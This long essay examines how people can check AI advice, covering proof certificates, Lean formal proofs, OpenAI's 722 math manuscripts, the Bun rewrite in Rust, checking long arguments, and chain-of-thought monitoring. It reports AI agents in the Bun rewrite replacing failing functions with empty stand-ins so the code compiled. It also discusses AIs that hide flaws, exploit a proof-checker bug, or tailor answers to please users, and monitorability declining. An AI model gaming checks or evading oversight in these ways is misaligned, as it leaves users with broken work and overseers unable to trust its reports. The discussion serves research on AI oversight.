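A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the maze has a way out. In the terms of the translator's rule, this check has a perfect detection rate for the answer "yes". But it can raise false alarms, because the AI may be right that there is a way out and still draw a route through a wall. A bad route therefore doesn't prove that the maze has no way out.

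Tests of a computer program have the opposite weakness, because a faulty program may pass them all. If the tests are correct, though, a failed test shows that the program has a fault. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Luu, in *Testing v. informal reasoning*, quotes this remark and objects to people concluding from it that informal reasoning about code matters more than testing.

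Whether a claim is easier to confirm or to refute depends on its form. One example can show that something exists, but showing that nothing of the kind exists requires ruling out every possibility. So the tenant could not tell from reading clause 14 whether another clause overrode it.

Some "no" answers also have certificates. If a maze on paper has no way through, an unbroken wall separates the entrance from the exit, and the AI could trace that wall instead of a route. In graph colouring, such as assigning exams to time slots, a "no" is harder to certify. If there are four exams and every two of them share a student, three slots are not enough, but three slots can also be too few when there is no such group. No known kind of certificate is short for every impossible timetable, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

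A claim that something is the best includes a negative claim, that nothing better exists. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which one is nearest. If an AI draws a path to one exit, the person can see that the exit is reachable but still has to work out the distances to the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest paths to all three exits would let the person check the answer. Even then, the person would have to trust that the AI had found the shortest path to each exit.

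The same difficulty affects one of Wei's own examples of an ideally verifiable task, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one. A computer can quickly confirm that the 11 fit and measure the hexagon around them. This is enough to tell which of two arrangements is better, but not to show that an arrangement is the smallest possible.

### The dispute over checking in general

Many people who hope to delegate work to AI rely on the principle that checking an answer is easier than producing one. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth disputed this in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the principle comes from experience with problems in NP. Solutions to those problems are easy to check by definition, so they don't show that checking is easier than solving in general.

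His counterexample concerns computer programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops. But no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and stop only if it finds one. To know whether that program halts, a person would have to know whether arithmetic is consistent.

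Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that people's confidence in the principle comes from ordinary life. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and a person can tell that software is useful to her without being able to write it. Christiano compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Someone who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need very precise instruments to check it, but she can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts can send back one she can't judge.

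Other commenters noted that the halting example leaves out the adviser's supporting evidence. Suppose an adviser multiplies two large primes, gives the recipient only the product, and claims that it has exactly two prime factors. The recipient would have to factor it to be sure. If the adviser includes the two primes, she can confirm the claim in moments. She can therefore require every answer to come with support she can check. Another commenter observed that, for a fixed question, checking need never be harder than solving, because the checker can always ignore the support and solve the question herself. This doesn't help someone who could not have solved it.

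If a person rejects answers that are too hard to check, some of the answers she rejects will be right, which raises the false alarm rate. This does little harm if the adviser can give her another answer in a simpler form, but if she can't follow the only good answer, she has to do without it.

Wentworth worried mainly about flawed answers that a checker would accept. A programmer can stick to methods she understands, but a checker has to evaluate whatever code she is given, and an adversary may have searched for code that looks fine but isn't. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If missing one carried the death penalty, he expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either. He thought that a meaningful probability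 of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI.

Whether a meaningful chance of detection is enough depends on the potential loss. A one-in-two chance of catching a padded expense claim may deter most people from padding. But if one undetected mistake would be irreversible, a similar chance of catching it still leaves a substantial risk of disaster.

Christiano also distinguished finding a flaw from confirming it. Telling whether a program has a security hole is extremely hard, but verifying a correct report of a particular hole is usually easy. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike makes the same argument in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, noting that if a second AI model points out potential bugs, a person can judge each one much more easily than they could have found it. This idea underlies proposals for AIs to debate one another in front of a human judge. However, a commenter on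 Wentworth's post pointed out that a person could keep fixing reported flaws without ever having grounds to believe that none remained.

Much then depends on whether there are flaws that a person could not recognise even after someone had pointed them out. Wentworth argued that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano replied that one could look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise. In software, someone who claims to have found a security hole can also prove it by attacking the program through it. Christiano had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly with guidance. This is some evidence for his view, but human programmers devised those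 tricks, and an AI more able than its overseer might devise better ones.

Wentworth's example refutes the general principle, but Christiano's reply shows that a person can delegate without relying on it, so long as she can insist on answers she can check and can recover from the errors that get through. The reply doesn't help someone who can't say what a good answer would be. Wentworth turned to that problem in 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He claimed that most goods in his house, from the refrigerator to the chair, would prove on investigation to be worse than they should be in ways he had never noticed. Because buyers don't notice such defects, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects research delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way.

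He also described choosing the best refrigerator for his long-term values as a problem outside NP. One commenter thought this confused an undefined question with one that is hard to compute, since complexity theory deals with exactly defined questions and "best for my long-term values" is not one. Others replied that a buyer doesn't need the best product. She can tell that a water bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one, and she is better off buying it than trying to make her own. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a purchase can be worth making and still have defects the buyer never discovers.

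### Research that experiments cannot settle

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how far people could evaluate AI systems' research on *alignment*, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. He divides research into three domains according to how people judge it. In what he calls "number go up" domains, a precise measurement, such as a model's error in predicting text from the internet, shows whether the work succeeded. In "normal science," researchers must also judge whether an experiment was worth doing and how to interpret it. But they can test an interpretation with further experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof, and Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating such work.

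"Conceptual research" has neither kind of support. People think about it and argue, and no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. He thinks that human judgment provides some signal in these fields, but that their persistent disagreements are a reason not to rely on it heavily. Some alignment research is conceptual, including work on overall strategy and attempts to identify dangers that nobody can yet test for. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part of alignment research first and using it to improve the methods for judging the rest.

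A critic replied that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking. The critic had found two figures for how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would probably have reproduced both. The critic argued that the lower figure measured how quickly the neurotransmitters left the gap between the cells, and that researchers had wrongly assumed they left by reabsorption rather than by drifting away. A scientist who only repeated measurements would not have thought of this.

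Carlsmith answered that his categories depend on how people can evaluate a claim, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it is not conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because experiments and mathematics could test it. Likewise, once somebody suggests that the lower figure measures the wrong thing, an experiment can probably test that.

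The critic accepted the definition but was not reassured by it. A scientist can usually verify an AI's report that a paper is missing an important idea, but she can't verify a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought this difficulty was similar to getting good suggestions from AI in other fields, at least if the AI is not deliberately withholding ideas. This reply bears on whether alignment research is harder to evaluate than other research, but it doesn't give the scientist a way to check the report that nothing is missing.

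Another commenter thought the three domains distracted from a simple scale of how hard answers are to verify. The commenter suggested that in biology, a few people may see the truth from indirect hints and then gather evidence until even the doubters accept it, while in philosophy they often have no such evidence to gather, so bad ideas survive. Carlsmith agreed that the scale is what ultimately matters, but he wanted to keep track of why a task is easy or hard to verify, above all whether experiments or formal methods can test the result.

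### Kinds of advice, from cheap to dear

The ranking below is rough, and a hard question from an early category may well take more work to check than an easy question from a later one.

- Factual look-up is cheap to check if the answer comes with a passage from a source that the person trusts and can open. It becomes expensive if the answer contains dozens of facts, or if it claims that something doesn't exist, such as a court ruling on a particular clause.
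- For a calculation, a person can repeat the work or use a cheaper partial check. Multiplying two 900-digit numbers by hand takes 810,000 single-digit multiplications. "Casting out nines", which compares remainders after division by nine, involves adding up only about 3,600 digits and catches roughly eight in nine random errors. It will not reveal that somebody entered last year's tax rate.
- Code has the advantage that one can run it. Ordinary use and prepared tests reveal many faults cheaply, but rare inputs and security holes cost much more to investigate. A computer can also check a formal proof about the code, if somebody has stated exactly what the code should do.
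- A diagnosis sometimes contains an obvious error. Fok and Weld mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights something outside the lung. A highlight in a plausible place does not confirm the diagnosis, however. That may take a specialist, a biopsy with its own risks, or months of waiting.
- Checking a forecast can be as simple as waiting, but the result arrives after the decision. A single result also proves little, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. For some questions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, no amount of information about the case would make the outcome certain. Before the event, a person can check only the forecast's data and reasoning, or how earlier forecasts turned out.
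- With strategy, the outcome may not show whether the advice was good even after it is known. A company can see whether it made money, but not what it would have made under another plan. Wentworth gives the related example of a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If it fails, no single worker can tell from the failure whether his part was to blame.
- Moral advice often has no outcome that would settle the matter. Suppose a chatbot advises a woman to move her father into a care home. She can cheaply check whether the home has a nurse on duty at night, and with more thought she can ask whether she would accept the same reasoning if a friend were in her place. Whether she owes it to her father to keep him at home is a question on which she can only think and argue, and people who have done both for years still disagree.

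## Proofs and tests that a machine can check

Mathematicians usually accept a long proof because a few experts have read it, and experts can miss a wrong sign on page 80. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks for such errors in their place. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. AI companies now use Lean to check proofs that their models write.

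### Statement, proof and kernel

To have Lean check a theorem, someone writes the statement and the proof in Lean's programming language. The statement is an exact formula. "There are infinitely many primes" becomes "for every whole number *n*, there is a prime *p* larger than *n*". The proof is code that derives this formula from definitions, earlier theorems and the rules of logic. People usually write this code as commands called *tactics*, such as one that simplifies an equation, and the tactics generate the detailed steps. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each step and rejects the proof if any breaks the rules.

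The Lean manual explains that a bug in a tactic can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel, which does nothing except check proofs, would reject the faulty proof the tactic produced. The kernel guards against unreliable authors in the same way. An AI may get 99 proofs in 100 wrong, but the one that passes is as valid as a famous mathematician's. If the kernel rejects a proof, the claim may still be true. This checking also lets people who have never met build on each other's work. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, suggests in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that this is what mathematicians like most about Lean.

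A person who relies on the theorem still has to know what the kernel accepted. That depends on the statement, the definitions of its terms, and any *axioms*, assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. The axioms are usually the easiest part to check. Lean comes with three standard ones, and authors can add others. A false axiom can make false theorems provable, but as Lean's *Axioms* explains, the program records which axioms each proof depends on, and anyone can print the list. Lean has no command for checking whether the statement means what its author intended.

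### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. It holds that if *n* is at least 3, no *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives this attempt to state it:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But in Lean, ℕ includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and its negation is easy to prove. An AI that started from this formula could correctly report that Lean had accepted a disproof, but the disproof would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the author had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because no number meets the condition.

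A mathematician who knows Lean would spot either mistake at a glance. Other statements depend on far more code. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that uses over 10,000 lines of definitions outside Lean's standard mathematical library. The company Axiom has used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups.

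According to Xena, the existence of the proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a classification, since a statement that left a group off the list would be false and therefore unprovable. But a proof would not help detect a statement that was accidentally too weak, because a weaker statement is easier to prove.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Around 45% came with Lean code, by Xena's count. OpenAI cautioned in its notes that some of the results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The next day it withdrew three papers because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI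 withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*).

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal checking works, because all three withdrawals stem from one mistake and more than half of the papers had no code. The mistake would probably have occurred in that group even if Lean made no difference. A stronger reason to expect fewer such errors in the checked papers is that Lean's kernel rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign.

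Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena found around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, so Lean had not checked that result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main result. Xena had the impression that the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete, and OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more as they became available.

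Five weeks after the release, many of the papers had not yet been through all the checks that Xena recommends, though its author saw no reason to expect failures. Meanwhile OpenAI had revised another 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The report also quotes a mathematicians' group that called the mass release a display of power rather than of scholarship and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven Lean experts, is generally optimistic about AI but raises concerns about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible, warning that the effort would probably do lasting damage if done poorly.

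Even a formal proof of the right theorem may leave the written proof unchecked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up, and concluded that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when the kernel accepts the result, so it may repair or replace an argument. This does no harm to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument still has to check it.

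Bastounis and his co-authors also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether programs halt. Their result is about methods that must work on every text, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from settling what one particular theorem means.

A paper may also claim more than its formal proof covers. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres, spaces that have the topology of an ordinary sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean's kernel accepted the proof that one such sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. But GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers make broader claims, including that infinitely many such spheres exist.

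### When the kernel is wrong

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid. It exploited a missing check in the kernel, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Another researcher reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the result, and the Lean team had a fix ready an hour later.

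An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the disproof. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case where such a checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura is more favourable to second checkers. Fooling both programs took two unrelated bugs, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, but Kumar's proof had gone through a week-old version. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code, so its agreement would have added no evidence. This is an example of *correlated errors*, where an adviser and a checker, or two checkers, fail on the same cases.

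Checking a proof with several checkers is now easy. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that Lean comes with four additional kernels, the programs that check proofs. Under heavy supervision, Claude wrote one of them and a proof of its consistency. That kernel can recheck Lean's whole mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

The Collatz case also qualifies the claim that the author's reliability doesn't matter. A careless author is very unlikely to hit on a kernel bug, but an AI that tries anything the kernel might accept could find one. The manual's guide to validating proofs accordingly distinguishes honest attempts from malicious ones, which may take extra steps to validate.

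For most users, a wrong statement is still the more likely problem. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to encounter a failure in the proof assistant. A test that the small website Artificial Wasteland ran on its own claims, prompted by Xena's post, supports him. *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but that 13 statements on its pages claimed more than the files prove.

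### What passing a test shows

Most software has no formal proof. Instead, programmers test it by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the ones they expect. Each test is a complete certificate for the case it covers, as long as the expected result is right and the program behaves the same way each time, but a set of tests is only a partial certificate for the program because there are usually too many possible inputs to try. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years.

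*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an unusually well-tested case. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Over 11 days in May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. At list prices, the AI would have cost about $165,000.

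Two features of the project made the new version easier to check. Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without translation. Rust's compiler also rejects code with certain memory errors, such as using memory after freeing it. In code that follows Rust's safety rules, this protection covers every input, so it is closer to a proof than to a test. About 4% of the new code was exempt from those rules.

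The AI agents sometimes passed a check in a way Sumner had not intended. When he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. The code then compiled, but the program no longer worked. Sumner changed the instructions, had at least two other instances of Claude look for faults in each piece of code, and read much of the code himself. He merged the new version into the project's main code only after it had passed the entire test suite, with no tests skipped or deleted. On one of the three operating systems, the suite made about 1.39 million comparisons.

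The translation had still introduced at least 19 new faults, which the team later found and fixed. In one, the Zig code performed a necessary step inside an *assertion*, a line that checks the program's state. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, so the step disappeared from those builds, while developers' builds kept it and worked. Another fault lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently none of the tests did.

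The tests had also missed older bugs. By July, the new version had fixed 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release. The team also used *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it breaks. Fuzzing Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, had led to around 15 proposed fixes after 100 billion runs.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, and his count of 19 faults predates any stable release. He had merged the code but was not yet confident enough to release it. In Lockwood (2026), *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, a sceptical developer found no release by 27 July and 2,475 AI-made changes waiting for a decision. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, was still waiting for a release in mid-August. But the new code was already in wide use by then, because Anthropic's coding tool Claude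 Code had run on it since June. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change.

Bun was a favourable case for testing because the old program showed what the new one should do. A person who asks an AI for an entirely new program usually has no earlier program to compare it with and no ready-made tests. If the AI also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into the program and the tests, and the program will then pass despite the error.

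### What can be translated, and at what cost

Lean can also check proofs about software. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how an AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the result correct. The theorem, which a presentation by Lean (2026) prints in full, is that compressing any data within a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original. This is what users need most from a compression program, but they also need it to make files smaller, and a program that left every file unchanged could satisfy the same kind of theorem.

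A program's *specification*, the exact statement of what it should do, can differ from what people want from it, and this gap can be dangerous. Cook looked into collision-avoidance software while working for Amazon's drone programme. The formally verified software was guaranteed to work if two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, which real aircraft don't do.

Advice suits a formal check if it follows from rules and facts that someone can write down exactly. An exam timetable fits this description, but advice about the tenant's lease is harder to check this way. Before Lean could check that sixty days' notice ends the lease, someone would have to turn all forty pages into formal rules. Whoever did that would have read the lease closely enough to answer the tenant's question, and a court might still interpret a clause differently. A tax rule that thousands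 of businesses use might be worth translating once, but the proof would still start from facts that Lean can't check, such as where the client is based. Similarly, no proof about a diagnosis can establish that the scan belongs to the right patient.

Formal proofs now take much less time to write. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, a company blog post (Thakker, 2026), compares the 17 hours it took to verify OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in Lean with an older estimate of 40 hours per textbook page. The comparison is loose because the older figure measures human labour, but the drop in time explains why mathematicians such as Taylor can now have their own papers checked with a subscription to an AI model. Very large proofs also need powerful hardware. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena reports that an attempt to compile it ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent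 a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Much of the remaining human work is getting the statement right. AI can write the statement too. Axiom's tool translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then proves it, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). But an AI that writes both the statement and the proof may translate the problem into an easier one. Comparator, a tool available from Lean's package site Reservoir, guards against this by checking that the proof matches a statement in a separate file and uses only listed axioms. A person can write that file, or have an expert approve it, before the AI starts.

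## Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

A proof assistant cannot check most advice, and often nobody can test the answer before the decision is due. Suppose the manager of a town's water supply asks an AI whether the existing reservoir will be enough for the next 30 years, and the AI answers "yes". A second reservoir would take ten years to build, so she has to decide now and cannot wait to see whether the AI was right. She can, however, examine its argument today. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes the same case for reading a model's reasoning, arguing that when a decision is difficult to supervise directly, understanding how the model made it becomes important.

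Say the argument has 60 steps. One calculates from a forecast of 1% annual population growth that the population will be about 35% larger in 30 years. Another infers from past repairs that the pipes will leak less and less. She can check the first with a calculator but has to use judgment on the second. Both are easier to assess than the argument's conclusion.

### What sixty steps cost

A step in an argument is sound if it follows from earlier steps or states a true premise. Suppose an adviser gives a 60-step argument whose conclusion depends on every step, and each step is sound with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that the whole argument is sound is then 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, so almost half of such arguments would be flawed. For 95% of them to be sound, the adviser could make only about one mistake in 1,170 steps.

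A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The reservoir may be large enough even if step 37 is wrong, but the manager would lose her reason for believing that it is.

She makes mistakes too. If she wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, she will object somewhere in about 45% of the arguments that are sound throughout. If she rejects an argument whenever she objects to a step, 45% is her false alarm rate for whole arguments, although she judges single steps very well. Longer arguments are worse:

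| Steps | Reading time at three minutes a step | Chance that every step is sound | Chance of objecting to a sound argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 90% | 10% |
| 60 | 3 hours | 55% | 45% |
| 300 | 15 hours | 5% | 95% |

The reading times are too low for long arguments because they leave out the time needed to compare steps with each other. For example, step 12 may assume a wet climate and step 50 a dry one. A 60-step argument has 1,770 pairs of steps and a 120-step argument has 7,140, so a reader who checked every pair for conflicts would do about four times the work for an argument twice as long.

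Reading every step still helps. Suppose the manager also catches 80% of faulty steps. If she reads all 60 steps and objects to none, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 55% to about 88%. But that would happen only about a third of the time, and about 37% of the arguments she objected to would be sound.

She can avoid many of those wrong rejections by asking the AI about the step instead of rejecting the whole argument. The AI could split step 23 into smaller steps or supply a source for it. This adds little work, since a sound 60-step argument would draw only 0.6 mistaken objections on average. If her second look were as accurate as her first and independent of it, she would wrongly reject only about 0.6% of sound arguments. But someone who misunderstood a term may well misunderstand it again, and a persuasive adviser may talk her out of a correct objection.

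Reading a random sample of the steps saves time but misses too much. If exactly one of the 60 steps is faulty, ten picked at random have only a 17% chance of including it, and she would have to read 57 to raise that to 95%. If one misunderstanding spoils three steps, the chance that a random ten include at least one of them rises to 43%. She would probably do better to choose the steps herself, starting with those that are doubtful and could change the answer. The leakage forecast may well meet both conditions, while the population sum is easy to get right.

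### Proofs that a few random glances can check

Computer scientists have found a way around this problem for formal proofs. The *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), from the early 1990s, shows that anyone with a proof can rewrite it so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits, the zeros and ones that encode it. Sudan's *Probabilistic Verification of Proofs* explains that every valid theorem has a proof that the checker always accepts. If the claim is false, the checker rejects any supposed proof with some fixed probability, however long the proof is.

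In *Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity*, Harsha and Sudan constructed probabilistically checkable proofs for which the checker reads 16 bits and rejects a false claim with probability close to one half. Ten independent checks would read 160 bits and accept a false claim about once in a thousand times.

Sudan stresses in *Probabilistically checkable proofs* that this works only if the proof is in the right format. The format has to spread each part of the proof over the whole text, and a simple code shows how. Suppose someone wants to send 60 numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree 59 or less takes those values at the points 1 to 60, and the sender transmits its values at 6,000 points instead. Two different such polynomials agree at 59 points at most. Changing one of the original 60 numbers therefore changes at least 5,941 of the 6,000 values, and comparing the two versions at one random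 point would reveal a difference 99% of the time. A checker has no correct version to compare against, so the early PCP constructions combined such codes with tests of whether the values are consistent with one another and whether the encoded proof follows the rules.

In an ordinary argument of 60 steps, a mistake in step 37 may leave the other steps unchanged. Tables of accounts are a partial exception, because one wrong entry makes both a row total and a column total wrong.

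The manager can't ask the AI to rewrite its argument in the PCP format, because the rewriting starts from a formal proof and no exact rule decides whether past repairs show that leakage will fall. The rewritten proof can also be enormous. In Harsha and Sudan's construction, its length grows slightly faster than the cube of the original's, so a million-bit proof would become more than 10¹⁸ bits long, although other constructions are far more compact. The checker learns that a valid proof exists, but nobody could learn how it goes by reading the rewritten version.

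### Arguments that nobody can read through

Mathematicians have argued since the 1970s about whether that is enough. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which is that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They used a computer to work through more cases than a person could check by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. He thought a proof must convince a rational reader, be expressible in formal terms, and be *surveyable*, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and check it. The four-colour proof was not surveyable. In his view, the computer's work was an experiment, and accepting the theorem on that basis changed what "theorem" and "proof" mean.

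Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Students fail to follow many proofs, but nobody rejects the proofs for that reason. The same applies to advice. A hydrologist might survey the reservoir argument in an afternoon, while the manager could not survey it at all. Fok and Weld cite a similar idea from psychology. According to Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who studied how groups solve problems, a member can demonstrate a correct answer to the others under four conditions. The group must agree on the terms and rules and have enough information to reach a solution. The members who could not solve the problem must know enough to recognise a solution, and the member who solved it must have the ability, motivation and time to show them. An AI adviser may have the time to explain, but the manager may not know enough to recognise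 a good explanation.

Tymoczko also imagined a supercomputer that reports that it has proved arithmetic contradictory, with a proof too long for any mathematician to understand. Should people believe it? The invalid Collatz disproof that Lean accepted was similar, but the contradiction behind it fitted into a short proof that people could examine.

Proof checkers have since confirmed the four-colour theorem, and few mathematicians now doubt it. But a checked proof can be as hard to survey as an unchecked one. Reading the 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take about 18 years. A hundred readers could split the work and finish in about nine weeks, but none of them would have seen how the whole proof fits together.

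Dividing the reservoir argument among six readers would likewise cut the reading time from three hours to half an hour. But if each reader wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, the group will still object to 45% of sound arguments. Someone would also have to check that the six parts use their assumptions consistently.

Following the argument also helps the manager when circumstances change. Suppose a brewery that uses a lot of water announces that it is moving to the town. She will know which steps to redo, whereas she would have to start again if she knew only that some valid argument led to "yes".

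### Faithful reasoning and checkable reasoning

An adviser's displayed reasoning is *faithful* if it shows how the adviser reached the answer. It is *checkable* if it lets the reader confirm that the answer is right. Reasoning can have either property without the other.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single, isolated decision, being able to check an answer using its explanation matters more than whether the explanation is faithful to how the answer was found. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of how people often solve a problem by fast intuition and then justify the answer by slower reasoning. The justification is unfaithful because the person did not find the answer that way, but it is all the listener needs if it lets her verify the answer. Their opposite case is a large linear model, which multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results. Printing all the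 numbers would show exactly how the model works, but nobody could use them to confirm that its answer is right.

This argument is convincing when the reader can check all of the reasoning. If an AI guesses that a maze has a way out and only then finds a route, the route is just as good. The reservoir argument differs in two ways. First, if the manager reads ten of the 60 steps, she relies on the adviser for the other 50, so it matters whether the adviser worked through them or made them up to fit the answer.

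Second, the argument rests on evidence, so further evidence can overturn it, which is not true of a valid proof. If the AI settled on "yes" first and then collected support for it, it might leave out a neighbouring town's plan to take water from the same river, and each of its 60 steps could still be reasonable on its own. A faithful record would at least show whether the AI had considered the river. Fok and Weld's ranking is therefore safer for proofs and drawn routes than for arguments that weigh evidence, even when only one decision is at stake.

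They accept that faithful explanations can help people learn over time what an AI can do, and that explanations are useful for debugging and regulatory audits. These uses concern how the AI will behave in other cases. Suppose a bank's AI refuses a loan because, according to its explanation, the applicant's debts are too large. The bank can confirm the debts, and the refusal may be correct under its own policy. But if the AI actually based its decision on her postcode, it may also refuse her neighbour, who has no debts. A regulator who wants to know how the AI treats applicants needs the real reason, even if the stated one would justify the refusal.

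Faithfulness also matters for judging an adviser's motives. The AI may have told the manager "yes" because it inferred that she hoped to avoid paying for a new reservoir. In that case, its argument might still hold up when she checks it, but she would have less reason to believe its next "yes", especially when she could not follow the argument.

### How much reasoning AI models still show

Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an unusual opportunity for safety, because overseers can read the reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper also warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may not last. OpenAI's 2025 study nevertheless describes the method as potentially far more effective than monitoring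 only a model's actions and outputs.

Reading the AI's reasoning for motives differs from checking its argument, because even a manager who understands no hydrology might recognise a sentence about giving her the answer she wants. A written intention to mislead her would be strong evidence against the AI. Finding no such intention would be weaker evidence in its favour, since the text may leave out some of what influenced the answer. That evidence is stronger if the model could not have solved the problem without writing out its working, because the important steps then have to appear in the text.

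*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes from pre-release tests of models that many properties that help overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

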